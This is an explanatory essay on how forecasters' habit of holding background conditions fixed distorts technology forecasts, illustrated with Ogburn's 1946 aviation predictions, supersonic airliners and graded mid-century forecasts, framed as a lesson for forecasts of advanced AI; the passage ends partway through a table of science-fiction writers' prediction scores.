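# How holding the rest of the world fixed distorts forecasts of advanced AI and its effects

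## What does it mean to hold the rest of the world fixed?

A technology forecast predicts what a machine or technique will be able to do, when it will arrive, how many people will use it, or what effects its use will have. The forecast's background conditions are everything outside the technology that affects the outcome, such as prices, laws, incomes, habits and other technologies. Forecasters often make the fixed-background assumption, which is that these conditions will stay the same or change only in ways that don't affect the outcome. This assumption appears in AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and in forecasts of how AI will affect work and incomes. It is easier to see in an older forecast whose outcome is known.

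In 1946 the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn published *The Social Effects of Aviation*, with help from Jean L. Adams and S. C. Gilfillan. Ogburn was a careful forecaster by the standards of the day. In 1937 he had chaired the first official technological forecasting exercise in the United States (Godin, 2010, *Innovation Without the Word*). The Smithsonian curator Dominick Pisano credits the book with restraint at a time of "intense and misguided optimism" about flying (U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight*).

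Ogburn's book traced the effects of one cause, aviation, on 21 areas of life, among them religion, crime, marketing and farming. It began with population, because changes in population affect almost everything else. "Aviation will probably have the effect of reducing the number of births slightly," Ogburn wrote, in a passage that Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* page takes from the sociologist Daniel Bell. Ogburn reasoned that families had put off the expense of a child to own a car, and that some would now do the same to own an aircraft.

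For about a year private flying seemed to be heading that way. Americans bought 33,254 personal planes in 1946, five times as many as in any earlier year, according to American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage*. Sales halved in 1947 and again in 1948. A 1945 Civil Aeronautics Administration report had forecast between 400,000 and two million personal planes by the end of the first peacetime decade. Time's *Private Planes on the Rise*, from the mid-1950s, put the private fleet at 66,000, about a sixth of the low end of that forecast. Even in 2018 Americans used only 143,178 aircraft mainly for personal or recreational flying, according to GAMA's *2019 Databook* (2020).

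Meanwhile, births in the United States rose by about half between 1945 and 1957. Infoplease's *Live Births and Birth Rates, by Year* lists 2,858,000 births in 1945, 3,632,000 in 1950 and 4,308,000 in 1957.

The baby boom did not by itself prove Ogburn wrong. He claimed that some families would be smaller than they would otherwise have been, which is compatible with a boom in births. Gilfillan had similarly defined the effect of an invention in 1945 as what remains after subtracting whatever people would have done without it, using its substitutes. The forecast still had two problems. Hardly anyone bought a plane, so there was hardly any effect, and a reader who took the forecast as guidance about the number of American children would have been badly misled.

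### Four ways to treat the background

A forecaster can treat background conditions in several ways, and "holding the rest fixed" is used loosely for more than one of them. In the table, T stands for the technology and B for the background.

| Treatment | What the forecaster assumes | In Ogburn's case |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | B keeps today's value | Births, incomes and house prices stay where they were in 1945 |
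| Continued on trend | B follows its own past path | Births go on moving as they had before the war |
| Changing without interaction | B may go anywhere, and the effect of T is the same wherever it goes | Births may boom, and each aircraft still costs its owner the same fraction of a child |
| Responding | B depends partly on T | Cheap flying moves families out to the country, and country life changes how many children they have |

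The simplest form of the fixed-background assumption is that the rest of the world doesn't change. A subtler form is that the rest of the world doesn't interact with the technology, so anyone who wants to know only the technology's effect can ignore everything else. Forecasters who use single-technology extrapolation, which continues the trend of one technology without modelling its surroundings, usually make the assumption without stating it.

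Assuming the background will continue on its own trend is often better than freezing it, but the trend can change. *The Big Change* (Allen, 1952) describes how social scientists forecast a US population of 132 or 133 million for 1940, close to the actual count of 131.7 million. On the same basis they forecast at most 145 million for 1950, but the count was 150.7 million, chiefly because the birth rate had jumped. A forecaster in 1946 who used the experts' population trend as background for aviation would therefore also have had the wrong background.

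The jump was also hard to interpret at the time. Births had averaged 2,434,000 a year in the five years before the war and reached 3,127,000 in 1943. *Wartime Population Changes in the United States*, a demographic study from just after the war, said this might be a temporary bulge if nothing fundamental had changed in the economy or in family values. Ogburn's general view of trends also suggested that the rise would be temporary. Duncan (1959), in *An Appreciation of William Fielding Ogburn*, reports that Ogburn thought trends were persistent and rarely turned sharply, and that even a major war had surprisingly little influence on them.

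Concurrent change here means change in background conditions between the date of a forecast and the date it refers to. Some of it is unrelated to the technology, and some is caused by it. Ogburn's theory allowed for the second kind. He described chains in which a technology changes industry, industry changes institutions such as government and the family, and these in turn change what people believe. The births forecast used one link from such a chain, from the cost of a plane to the size of a family, and the argument works best if the family's budget does not change.

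### Feasibility, timing, adoption and effects

How much a fixed background matters depends on the kind of forecast. A forecast can be about whether something can be made to work at all (feasibility), when it will happen (timing), how many people will use it (adoption), or what will follow from their using it (effects).

Private flying went through all of these. An easily flown plane was feasible. Just before the war, the engineer Fred Weick introduced the Ercoupe, a two-seater that would not spin and that its pilot steered with a wheel, like a car. (Experienced pilots disliked the simplified controls, which could be dangerous in a gust near the ground.) Timing already depended more on the rest of the world. In 1933 Eugene Vidal, who ran federal aviation policy, announced a "poor man's airplane" at $700. According to American Heritage, manufacturers objected that the metal alone would cost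 $360, and government lawyers raised an objection unrelated to aeronautics, that public works money could not go to private planes.

Private planes had to compete with cars. The American Historical Association's *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?* (1945), a GI Roundtable pamphlet, pointed out that a plane could get its owner from St. Louis to Buffalo but could not take the children to school, and so had "the automobile to reckon with." The Aerospace Industries Association's *Planes* (1946) instead compared the number of certificated pilots, more than 250,000, with the 32,900 privately owned planes and inferred a tremendous increase in production. By 1949 there were 525,194 civilian pilots, according to Plane & Pilot's *Plane Facts*, but output fell from 15,594 planes in 1947 to 2,302 in 1951. Evidently a shortage of pilots had not been holding sales back.

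The sources disagree about what caused the slump in aircraft sales. General Aviation News (2020) attributes it to the downturn of 1948 and 1949. American Heritage denies that recession was the cause, noting that household appliances kept selling well. Sales had already halved in 1947, which supports American Heritage, at least on how the slump began. Plane & Pilot's *If You Build Them, They Will Come* repeats a theory that families who had to choose bought a house first. That is plausible but unproven, and the limits of the aircraft themselves would explain much of the slump without it.

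Effects come last and depend on all the rest. There are three reasons to expect exposure to the background to grow along this list.

- **More conditions have to hold.** A plane must work before anyone buys it, and many people must buy it before it can change the birth rate. Ogburn knew the obstacles well. In a 1947 article that Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* excerpts, he considered a machine that would print a newspaper in the home by radio. Ordinary newspapers were cheap. Farmers might want the machine, but only those with electric wiring could use it, many would rather buy something else, and the radio already gave them the news for less. Wiring here is a complementary technology, one that the first technology needs in order to be useful.
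- **More time passes.** Gilfillan estimated that major inventions took on average 24 years to go from a first working machine or patent to practical use, 14 more to commercial success and another 12 to important use. A forecast of effects made when the machine first works may therefore have half a century of concurrent change to get through.
- **The technology's share shrinks.** Ogburn reckoned, very roughly, that if four influences converge on the first change in a chain, any one invention accounts for a quarter of it, and that if six more converge on the next change its share falls to a tenth.

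This is only a tendency, since some effects follow from use against almost any background. In Ogburn's example, if tens of thousands of cars pass through a crossroads, there will be accidents. But the historical record is consistent with the tendency. The historian George Wise graded American predictions from 1890 to 1940 and found that those about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than those about the technologies themselves.

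### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if stated conditions hold, without a claim that they will. For example, "If a million families buy aircraft and pay for them by having fewer children, births will fall" is conditional. An unconditional forecast includes the claim that the conditions will hold. Ogburn's sentence about births was unconditional in form, even though it included "probably" and "slightly".

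Ogburn also made conditional forecasts. Duncan reports that he foresaw average family income doubling between 1950 and the end of the century, assuming that technology kept developing and no catastrophe occurred. A catastrophe would have made the forecast useless to anyone planning for the year 2000, but it would not have made it false.

That immunity makes conditional forecasts hard to grade. They are useful for comparing two policies, which requires the same background for both. But when the forecaster doesn't write the condition down, or a reader drops it, a statement about a world like today's with one thing changed can be mistaken for a statement about the future. A claim about a difference, in Gilfillan's sense, is separate from a conditional forecast. It can be unconditional, as in "births will be lower than they would have been", but births could still rise or fall if it is true.

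### Splitting the error

These distinctions can be put into a formula. Let the outcome be f(T, B). The forecaster expects the technology to reach T̂ and leaves the background at its present value B0, so the forecast is f(T̂, B0). In the event the technology reaches T1 and the background reaches B1. The total error, outcome minus forecast, is

f(T1, B1) − f(T̂, B0) = [f(T1, B1) − f(T1, B0)] + [f(T1, B0) − f(T̂, B0)]

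The first bracket is the background error, which comes from changes in the rest of the world. The second is the technology error, which would have remained even if the rest of the world had not changed. The term f(T1, B0) appears in both and cancels. Nobody observes it, because it describes a world with the new technology and the old background, so dividing a real forecast's error into these two parts requires estimating that term. The formula applies only if the forecaster has the right f. If the analogy between planes and cars was mistaken, that adds a third error.

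Ogburn gave no fleet size in the births passage, so applying the formula requires figures from elsewhere. Let T be the number of private aircraft, and let T̂ be 400,000, the low end of the Civil Aeronautics Administration's range. A generous assumption is that each aircraft reduces births by one per decade. With births otherwise frozen at the 1945 level, the forecast for 1957 is 2,858,000 minus 40,000, or 2,818,000. Actual births were 4,308,000, so the forecast is 1,490,000 too low. With the real fleet of about 66,000 and the 1945 background, births would have been 2,851,400. The technology error is therefore 33,400, and the background error is 1,456,600, or 98 percent of the total.

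If the forecast is only about the difference aviation makes, the baby boom is irrelevant. On the same assumptions, aviation should have prevented 40,000 births a year but in fact prevented 6,600, and the whole error comes from the size of the fleet. But the fleet was small partly because of cars and perhaps because of houses, which were background conditions for the adoption of aircraft. An error that counts as technological in the equation for births can therefore be a background error in the equation for planes. Anyone sorting old forecasts by cause of failure has to decide which equation they are using.

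Suppose a factory employs 100 people to make 100 units. A forecaster correctly predicts that a new machine will halve the labour needed per unit and, holding demand fixed, concludes that employment will fall to 50. But demand grows to 2.2 times its original level, so the factory makes 220 units and employs 110 people. The forecaster predicted a 50 percent fall in employment, and it rose 10 percent. The whole error of 60 jobs comes from the background assumption that demand would not change. Employment would have risen with any growth in demand beyond a doubling.

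Errors can also partly cancel. Suppose the forecaster had expected labour per unit to fall only to 0.6, and so predicted 60 jobs. The forecast would then miss by 50 jobs instead of 60, because a technology error of −10 offsets part of the background error of +60. The split between the two errors depends on the order in which they are measured. At the new level of demand, the technology error is −22 and the background error is +72, though the total is still 50. The two splits differ because technology and demand multiply each other, an interaction that a fixed background leaves out.

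The factory ends up with 110 workers either way, but the machine's effect on employment depends on why demand grew. If rising population and incomes would have raised demand to 2.2 times its original level anyway, the factory would have needed 220 workers without the machine. The machine's effect in Gilfillan's sense is then a loss of 110 jobs, more than twice what the forecaster feared. If demand grew only because the machine made the product cheaper, the factory would still employ 100 people without it, so the machine added 10 jobs.

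## How can change elsewhere overturn a forecast about one technology?

In the factory example, only one background condition changed: demand for the factory's product. Most technologies depend on many conditions, and which of them changes determines whether a forecast is too high or too low. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that people concentrate on whether an invention will work, although much remains uncertain after it does. He called his evidence anecdotal and chose cases for their economic importance, so they help explain how forecasts go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

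### A complementary technology arrives, or doesn't

Bell Labs, the Bell telephone company's research laboratory, was slow to patent the laser. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for research on it, recalled that Bell's patent department at first refused to patent it because optical waves "had never been of any importance to communications."

The lawyers were right about the telephone network they knew, because a laser was no use to a telephone company without something to carry its light. The optical fibre of the early 1960s, which doctors used to look inside patients, was too crude for telephone calls. In 1966 the best transatlantic cable carried 138 conversations at once. The first fibre cable across the Atlantic, in 1988, carried 40,000, and the cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million. Rosenberg notes that even an excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry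 did not discuss fibre.

A forecaster will predict too little if they leave out a complementary technology that later arrives, and too much if they count on one that arrives late. Anyone who expected electricity to transform factories soon after the dynamos of the early 1880s would have been about 40 years early, because the gains did not show up clearly in measured productivity until the 1920s. Practical electric motors took time to develop, and owners then had to redesign factories laid out around a steam engine. Owners whose buildings were still usable did not rush to do this. Only a quarter of American factories used electric power in 1910, but three quarters did in 1930.

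A complement may itself depend on another change. In the early 1930s aircraft designers disagreed about whether to retract the wheels in flight or leave them down inside streamlined covers. Retraction reduced drag, but the hydraulic cylinders leaked. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996) describes how Niels Christensen, an independent inventor working on car brakes, perfected a rubber ring that stopped such leaks. He patented it in 1937 but could not interest manufacturers until the aircraft build-up of the Second World War. *Perpetual Uncertainty* calls the ring critical, which may overstate its importance slightly. The manufacturer John Northrop had begun moving to retractable wheels after 1934, as planes got faster, so the ring improved a design that was already prevailing.

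Some underestimates are harder to classify. In the late 1940s many people thought that a handful of computers would meet the whole world's demand. That forecast was reasonable for machines like the ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, which had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long. Then engineers replaced the tubes with transistors. The forecasters made a technology error if the transistor counts as part of the computer, or a background error if it counts as a separate invention that computers needed.

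### A rival appears, or the old technology improves

Forecasts of when a new technology will replace an old one often compare the future version of the new one with the present version of the old one, so they predict the replacement too early. Shipbuilders made some of the greatest improvements ever to wooden sailing ships between 1850 and 1880, just after iron-hulled steamships arrived. Better hulls made the sailing ships faster and gave them more room for cargo, and labour-saving machinery cut their crews by two thirds. Gas lamps also improved most just after the electric light bulb appeared.

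The threat from steam may have led shipbuilders to improve sailing ships, but Rosenberg concedes that the timing may have been a coincidence. This matters for the theory because a reaction to steam would mean that the background depended on the technology rather than changing independently. In either case, a forecaster in 1850 who compared future steamships with the sailing ships then in port would have been wrong. Telephone companies similarly found a way to send 24 conversations down a pair of wires that had carried one, and such improvements often delayed the next generation of equipment.

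Forecasts for a technology turn out too high when an unexpected rival appears. Communication satellites had excellent prospects until the 1980s, when optical fibre turned out to have far more capacity than satellite planners had allowed for. The fibre cables that made the laser valuable to telephone companies thus made the forecasts for satellites too high. Rivals also displaced some of the technologies that Japanese experts had forecast in national surveys. By the mid-1990s, electronic sensors that gave doctors sharper pictures were replacing fibre in medicine, its original use.

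### Incomes, prices and demand shift

Changes in demand can make forecasts too high or too low. Rosenberg (1994), in *Telecommunications*, recalls that about 15 years earlier at least one authoritative source had predicted a "spectacular boom" in Citizens' Band radio, the two-way sets many American drivers used to talk to each other. Sales grew rapidly, then suddenly fizzled. A forecaster who projected the early sales forward would have been right briefly and then badly wrong, without any change in what the radios could do.

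Forecasters can also underestimate a technology by assuming that people's habits will stay the same. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in a reply to Rosenberg, quotes a 1939 prediction in the New York Times that television would never seriously compete with radio, because people would have to keep their eyes on a screen and "the average American family hasn't time for it." This was a fair description of how families spent their time in 1939. The forecast failed because families rearranged their evenings, partly in response to television.

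Prices work in the same way, except that a single change can help one technology and hurt a competing one. Higher fuel prices hurt a fast aircraft that burns a lot of fuel and help a slower one that burns less. We therefore cannot say in general whether holding fuel prices at today's level makes aviation forecasts too optimistic.

### Law and public values shift

Supersonic airliners are an unusually good case because several groups published forecasts for them and some recorded their assumptions. At an airline industry conference in 1967, according to FlightGlobal, forecasters predicted a market for 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978. The British Aircraft Corporation, which was building Concorde with a French partner, expected to sell at least 250. Passengers had chosen faster aircraft since commercial aviation began, and the forecasters assumed they would continue to do so.

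The United States had its own project, a Boeing aircraft that would carry 300 people at 1,786 miles per hour. While Boeing and Lockheed were still competing for the contract, Time's *Aviation* reported that the estimated world market had grown from 200 planes to 400. By about 1967 Powers and Power, in *The Supersonic Transport*, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paper, put the potential market at up to 1,200 aircraft and thought airlines could be flying them before the end of 1974.

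Most of Powers and Power's paper is about an obvious difficulty, the sonic boom, which is the thunder-like noise people hear when the shock wave from a supersonic aircraft passes over them. For about six months in 1964, fighter planes produced eight booms a day over Oklahoma City, at 1.5 to 2 pounds per square foot of extra pressure, so that researchers could study the residents' reactions. Powers and Power warned that fighters were not airliners and that the residents had known the tests were coming. Still, they wrote that people tended to get used to booms and to accept them as they accept a car backfiring. They were assuming that the public would become more tolerant of the noise.

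Other analysts had allowed for the possibility that overland flight would be restricted. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) describes an August 1965 study by a Pentagon task force under the economist Stephen Enke, which expected sales of only about 100 American supersonic airliners by 1985 if sonic booms restricted their routes. The gap between 100 and 1,200 suggests how much could depend on a condition outside the aircraft, though it does not measure the effect of the restriction, because the two estimates had different dates and probably different methods.

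The restriction came in 1973, when the FAA prohibited civil supersonic flight over the United States because researchers could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept. Before that, Friends of the Earth had bought full-page newspaper advertisements against the supersonic transport, and a committee that President Nixon had appointed to support the aircraft had condemned it. *S.S.T. Vote* (The Press, 1971) reported that the Senate rejected further funding by 51 votes to 46 in March 1971 and refused to revive the project by 58 to 37 in May. At that point, 26 airlines had 122 of the aircraft on order.

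People disagree about how much law and public values contributed to the failure. The Mercatus Center, which wants the ban repealed, argued in 2016 that it had played a significant role in delaying new supersonic aircraft. But the formal ban came two years after the American project ended, although officials had already ruled out flights over land. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* reports that the final debates in Congress were almost entirely about whether the plane made economic sense. Technical problems also contributed. Boeing's estimate of the aircraft's weight rose from 500,000 pounds in 1966 to 675,000 in 1967. A heavier aircraft makes a louder boom, so this engineering error made the legal problem worse.

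A later study, the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft* (1980), correctly assumed that the law would let supersonic airliners fly only over water, but most of its scenarios still turned out wrong. It estimated a market for 300 to 500 of these aircraft by 2010, but Concorde retired in 2003 without a successor. The study presented its figures as scenarios and included a base case in which nobody built a new supersonic airliner, which is what happened. Its companion chapter, *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*, listed fuel costs, passenger numbers and route lengths alongside environmental limits, so a forecast that was right about the law could still be wrong about these other conditions.

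The law may now change in the other direction. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes replacing the ban with a limit on sonic boom pressure of 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground, about a fourteenth of the weakest planned booms over Oklahoma City. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that the rule was still a proposal in August, when Congress was considering a related bill. A forecaster who assumed in 1967 that the law would stay permissive was wrong within six years, while one who assumed in 1974 that the ban would stay was right for half a century, though that forecast may soon prove too low on the number of supersonic aircraft.

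### People respond to the technology or to the forecast

The technology itself caused some of these changes. Nobody campaigned against supersonic airliners until governments proposed to build them. Mokyr faults Rosenberg for leaving out this kind of resistance, which can come from people who expect to lose from an invention or who simply disapprove of it. Forecasts that ignore resistance overestimate adoption. People also respond to a technology by looking for complements, as they did when cheap electricity created a demand for machines that could use it, and a forecaster who leaves that out will predict too little adoption.

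People can also respond to a forecast before the technology exists. While Boeing was designing the 747, it was also working on a supersonic airliner, and many people in the company believed the faster aircraft would soon take all the passengers. Joe Sutter, who led the 747's engineering, had trouble getting people to work on it. Since the 747 seemed likely to end up carrying freight, Boeing made its main deck wide enough for two eight-foot containers side by side. The 747 became the first widebody airliner and, according to FlightGlobal, the best-selling large jet in history.

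Belief in the supersonic forecast thus helped produce the widebody 747, the most successful rival to supersonic aircraft. It is unclear how much this hurt supersonic aircraft. Enke's task force had warned that cheaper subsonic fares would especially hurt the large American supersonic model, and widebodies were meant to make flying cheap. But a narrower 747 might have hurt supersonic aircraft about as much, and the early 747s also had problems.

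Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. In 1963 Pan American, the leading American airline on international routes, took options on six Concordes, and President Kennedy announced an American supersonic project the next day. The options were not the only reason, since studies had been under way for some time, but Horwitch argues that fear of a successful Concorde kept the American project going through years when it might otherwise have collapsed. Without that fear, a forecast that the United States would start work on a supersonic airliner would have been less likely to come true. Belief in supersonic travel pushed Boeing's two aircraft in different directions, so the direction of the error depends on who believes the forecast and what they can do about it.

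### One shock moves many conditions

By the 1971 votes, air travel was slumping, fuel prices were rising, new jets were sitting idle and the aerospace industry was in recession. Boeing had booked no new airline orders in 1970 and cut 88,000 jobs in three years. Some of these problems were connected. A recession reduces travel and so leaves aircraft idle, which makes airlines less willing to borrow for new ones.

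FlightGlobal points to the environmental pressure and economic trouble that followed the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, and to the later oil crises. The environmental movement had its own origins, so these did not all share one cause. The oil shock of 1973 came too late to explain the American cancellation, but it fell within the period in which the airline industry's forecasters had expected 1,250 sales.

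A shock can also help a technology, as the war helped Christensen's rubber ring. Whether it helps or hurts, it produces larger errors than a forecaster would expect from looking at the conditions separately. It also affects many forecasts at once. Ten aviation forecasts made in 1967, for example, would not have been independent, because more expensive fuel and a slump in travel would affect most of them.

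### How the errors combine

Horwitch lists several obstacles to the American airliner, including technical difficulties, doubtful economics, bureaucratic conflict, noise and worries about the ozone layer, and thinks any one of them might have stopped it. When a project faces many obstacles, a small chance of failure from each can add up to a large chance of failure overall.

Suppose that an outcome needs five background conditions to stay as they are. These might be the price of fuel, a law, travellers' incomes, public tolerance and the absence of a rival. Each has a 90 percent chance of lasting a decade, and they are independent of one another. The probability that all five last the decade is

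0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If the risk is the same in the next decade, the probability that all five conditions last both decades is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A forecaster who considered the conditions one at a time would have judged each of them safe, but at least one would probably fail within 20 years. To be 90 percent confident that all five will last one decade, the forecaster would need to be about 98 percent confident in each.

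Independence is a strong assumption. If all five conditions always fail together, the probability that all five last a decade is 0.90, the same as for one. If no two ever fail in the same decade, their 10 percent risks add up, and the probability is 0.50. Shocks that break all the conditions at once move the probability towards 0.90. Suppose each decade has a 5 percent chance of such a shock, and the remaining risks are independent and just large enough to keep each condition's chance of lasting the decade at 90 percent. The probability that all five last is then 0.72.

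| How the five conditions fail | All last one decade | All last two decades |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same decade | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Independently | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Partly through a common shock | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Always together | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Independently, with a substitute for half of the failures | 0.77 | 0.60 |

In the last row, all five count as lasting if a substitute replaces each one that fails. The table treats the two decades as independent.

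Correlation helps here because the outcome needs every condition, so failures do less damage when they come together. In every row but the last, an average of half a condition fails per decade, and those rows differ in how the failures cluster. Correlation hurts if an outcome needs only one of the five conditions to survive, because all five are then more likely to fail in the same decade. The chance of that is one in 100,000 with independent conditions and about 5 percent with the common shock.

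Rosenberg thought that people rarely know how such uncertainties are related, and doubted that a well-defined best strategy exists without that knowledge. In the example, if each condition has a 90 percent chance of lasting a decade, the chance that they all last could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. Mokyr adds that technology, science and institutions evolve together and influence one another, so anyone who can't predict institutions can't predict technology. That seems too strong, since some technologies need little from institutions, but it is a good reason to distrust the row for independent conditions.

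Substitutes raise the probability further. If there is an even chance that something else will do the job of any condition that fails, the effective chance for each rises from 90 to 95 percent, and for all five from 0.59 to 0.77. The scope for substitutes depends heavily on the forecast's wording. A forecast that satellites would carry most calls between continents needed fibre to stay primitive, while a forecast that such calls would become plentiful could have come true through wires, coaxial cables, microwaves, satellites or fibre. If two independent routes to the same result each depend on five conditions of their own, each with a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that at least one route survives the decade is 0.83.

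Multiplying conditions can make a forecast too pessimistic, partly because people tend to list the requirements of the route they have in mind and then treat the product as the probability of the result. But 0.59 is only the probability that nothing on the list changes. Some changes help, while others cause a delay, as with electric factories, or reduce sales without ending them. People who want a technology to succeed will also try to repair whatever breaks. A forecaster who multiplies therefore has to check, for each condition, whether the outcome fails without it.

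Forecasters can also make the opposite error of leaving conditions off the list. If the conditions are independent and each has a 90 percent probability, adding a sixth lowers the combined probability for one decade to 0.53, and adding a seventh lowers it to 0.48. Leaving a condition out of the calculation has the same effect as treating it as certain, even when it was left out because nobody had thought of it. FlightGlobal doubts that many people in 1967 could have foreseen the environmental and economic pressures of the following years.

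## How accurate were mid-century technology forecasts?

In 1967, when airline forecasters were predicting sales of 1,250 supersonic airliners, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. The book drew on work at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation co-founded by Kahn, a nuclear strategist. One of its lists names 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely before the end of the century. Because the list is long and has a deadline, it can be used to count how many forecasts failed, while a single case like the supersonic airliner can help explain how a forecast goes wrong.

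### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade Kahn and Wiener's list of forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy describes the procedure in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). Each judge worked alone and scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 ("Okay") a good one that had come true, a 3 ("Not Yet") one that might still come true, a 4 ("Oops") one that was wrong, and a 5 ("What?") one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard.

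Under this rule, a forecast can fail even when nearly all the judges thought it had come true. If seven judges give it a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such scores is technically improper, because the categories are ranked but not evenly spaced. Without the raw scores, he could only guess that averaging made little difference to the overall result.

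The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation and mining, and cheap, reasonably effective missile defence from the ground.

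Broad wording helped some forecasts come true. Kahn and Wiener suggested satellites, lasers and "light pipes" as possible means of cheap communication, so their forecast held even though optical fibre later took business from satellites. Wording also led the judges to differ greatly over how many of the 100 forecasts had come true. They agreed most about plain forecasts, such as the one on satellite broadcasts, and least about ones like "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which one judge could call a hit because of aerobics and another a miss because people had always exercised.

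Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, which the Bell Labs summary lists as infrastructure and transportation, health, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. No other field exceeded 50 percent, and the other eight together must have averaged less than 45 percent.

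Albright's explanation is that computing and communications equipment had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, a trend already apparent in 1967. Falling costs also made it cheaper to try new things, so more people could learn and contribute, which kept the trend going. This would support extrapolating a single technology wherever such a trend exists. But Albright found the explanation after seeing which field had done best, and one field out of nine is little evidence for a rule. Aircraft had also been getting faster for a long time by 1967, and people who relied on that trend were wrong. Perhaps the difference is that Albright's rule requires falling costs as well as rising capability. Or "pervasive business use of computers" may have been easier to achieve than human hibernation.

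Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston and a former colleague of Albright's, was surprised by the low score and rechecked the 100 forecasts. Hines found that 49 percent had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25 percent had come close. A grader who counted the close ones as correct could have reported 74 percent.

### How confident were the authors?

It is hard to say whether 45 percent is good. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely the same 100 innovations were, so Muehlhauser had no baseline. We have only the forecasters' description of their own confidence. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates."

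If Kahn and Wiener meant that 90 to 95 of their 100 forecasts would come true, they were hugely overconfident. They would have done much worse than untrained people, who tend to be right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure of their answers to fairly hard general knowledge questions.

Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which they agreed only that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a "great likelihood", perhaps 65 to 90 percent each. They should then have expected between 59 hits (90 × 0.65) and 86 (95 × 0.9). They would still have been overconfident, but by less.

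Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because of the second list, which has 25 less likely innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which corresponds to probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. If every innovation on the main list was more likely than that, each must have had a probability above 83 percent. But the phrase is too loose to imply an exact cutoff, and one list can be less likely than another overall even if some of their items overlap in probability. Still, the second list makes it hard to believe that Kahn and Wiener gave the innovations on the main list only even odds, and about half of those innovations happened.

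They might have objected to having their forecasts scored at all, since they wrote in their book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser nevertheless found hundreds of statements in it that read most naturally as predictions. There is also a statistical reason to judge the record somewhat leniently. Like the aviation forecasts of the same year, these 100 were not independent, since they all came from one institute at one time.

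### Forecasts made before the war

An older study, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), covers many forecasters instead of two. It compared Americans' predictions about technology and its effects with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. This standard is more generous than Albright's, whose judges would presumably have marked a prediction that was still coming true as "Not Yet".

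Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject was not related to it at all. Predictions that the status quo would continue were neither significantly more nor significantly less accurate than predictions of change, so in Wise's sample assuming no change was not the safer guess that forecasters may take it to be. These results cover only explicit predictions, though, and the conditions that forecasters held fixed without saying so could have behaved differently.

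Wise found that predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This may be because effects depend more on the rest of the world, but it may also be because people make wilder claims about society than about machines. Forecasts about AI may show the same pattern. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a review of a 2021 forecast of AI's next five years, reports that specific technical claims seemed generally more accurate than claims about broader effects on society. This is weak evidence, because the reviewer got that impression from skimming the predictions.

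### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply was that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. To test this, Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, explains that they had thought a lot about future technology but were famous for entertaining stories, so choosing them should not amount to choosing people who had guessed right. (Their fame may not be entirely independent of their foresight, since a writer whose future soon looked silly might not have lasted.)

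Arb searched only the three writers' nonfiction for predictions. In about eight weeks it collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, roughly a third of that nonfiction. Graders gave each prediction 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if unambiguously wrong. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned one using the average horizon of the writer's dated predictions. It also offered readers $5 for each cell in the data that they got it to change.

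Karnofsky's headline figures cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous cases and near misses. The last column of the table counts the excluded predictions as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Score without the ambiguous cases | Score if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
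| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
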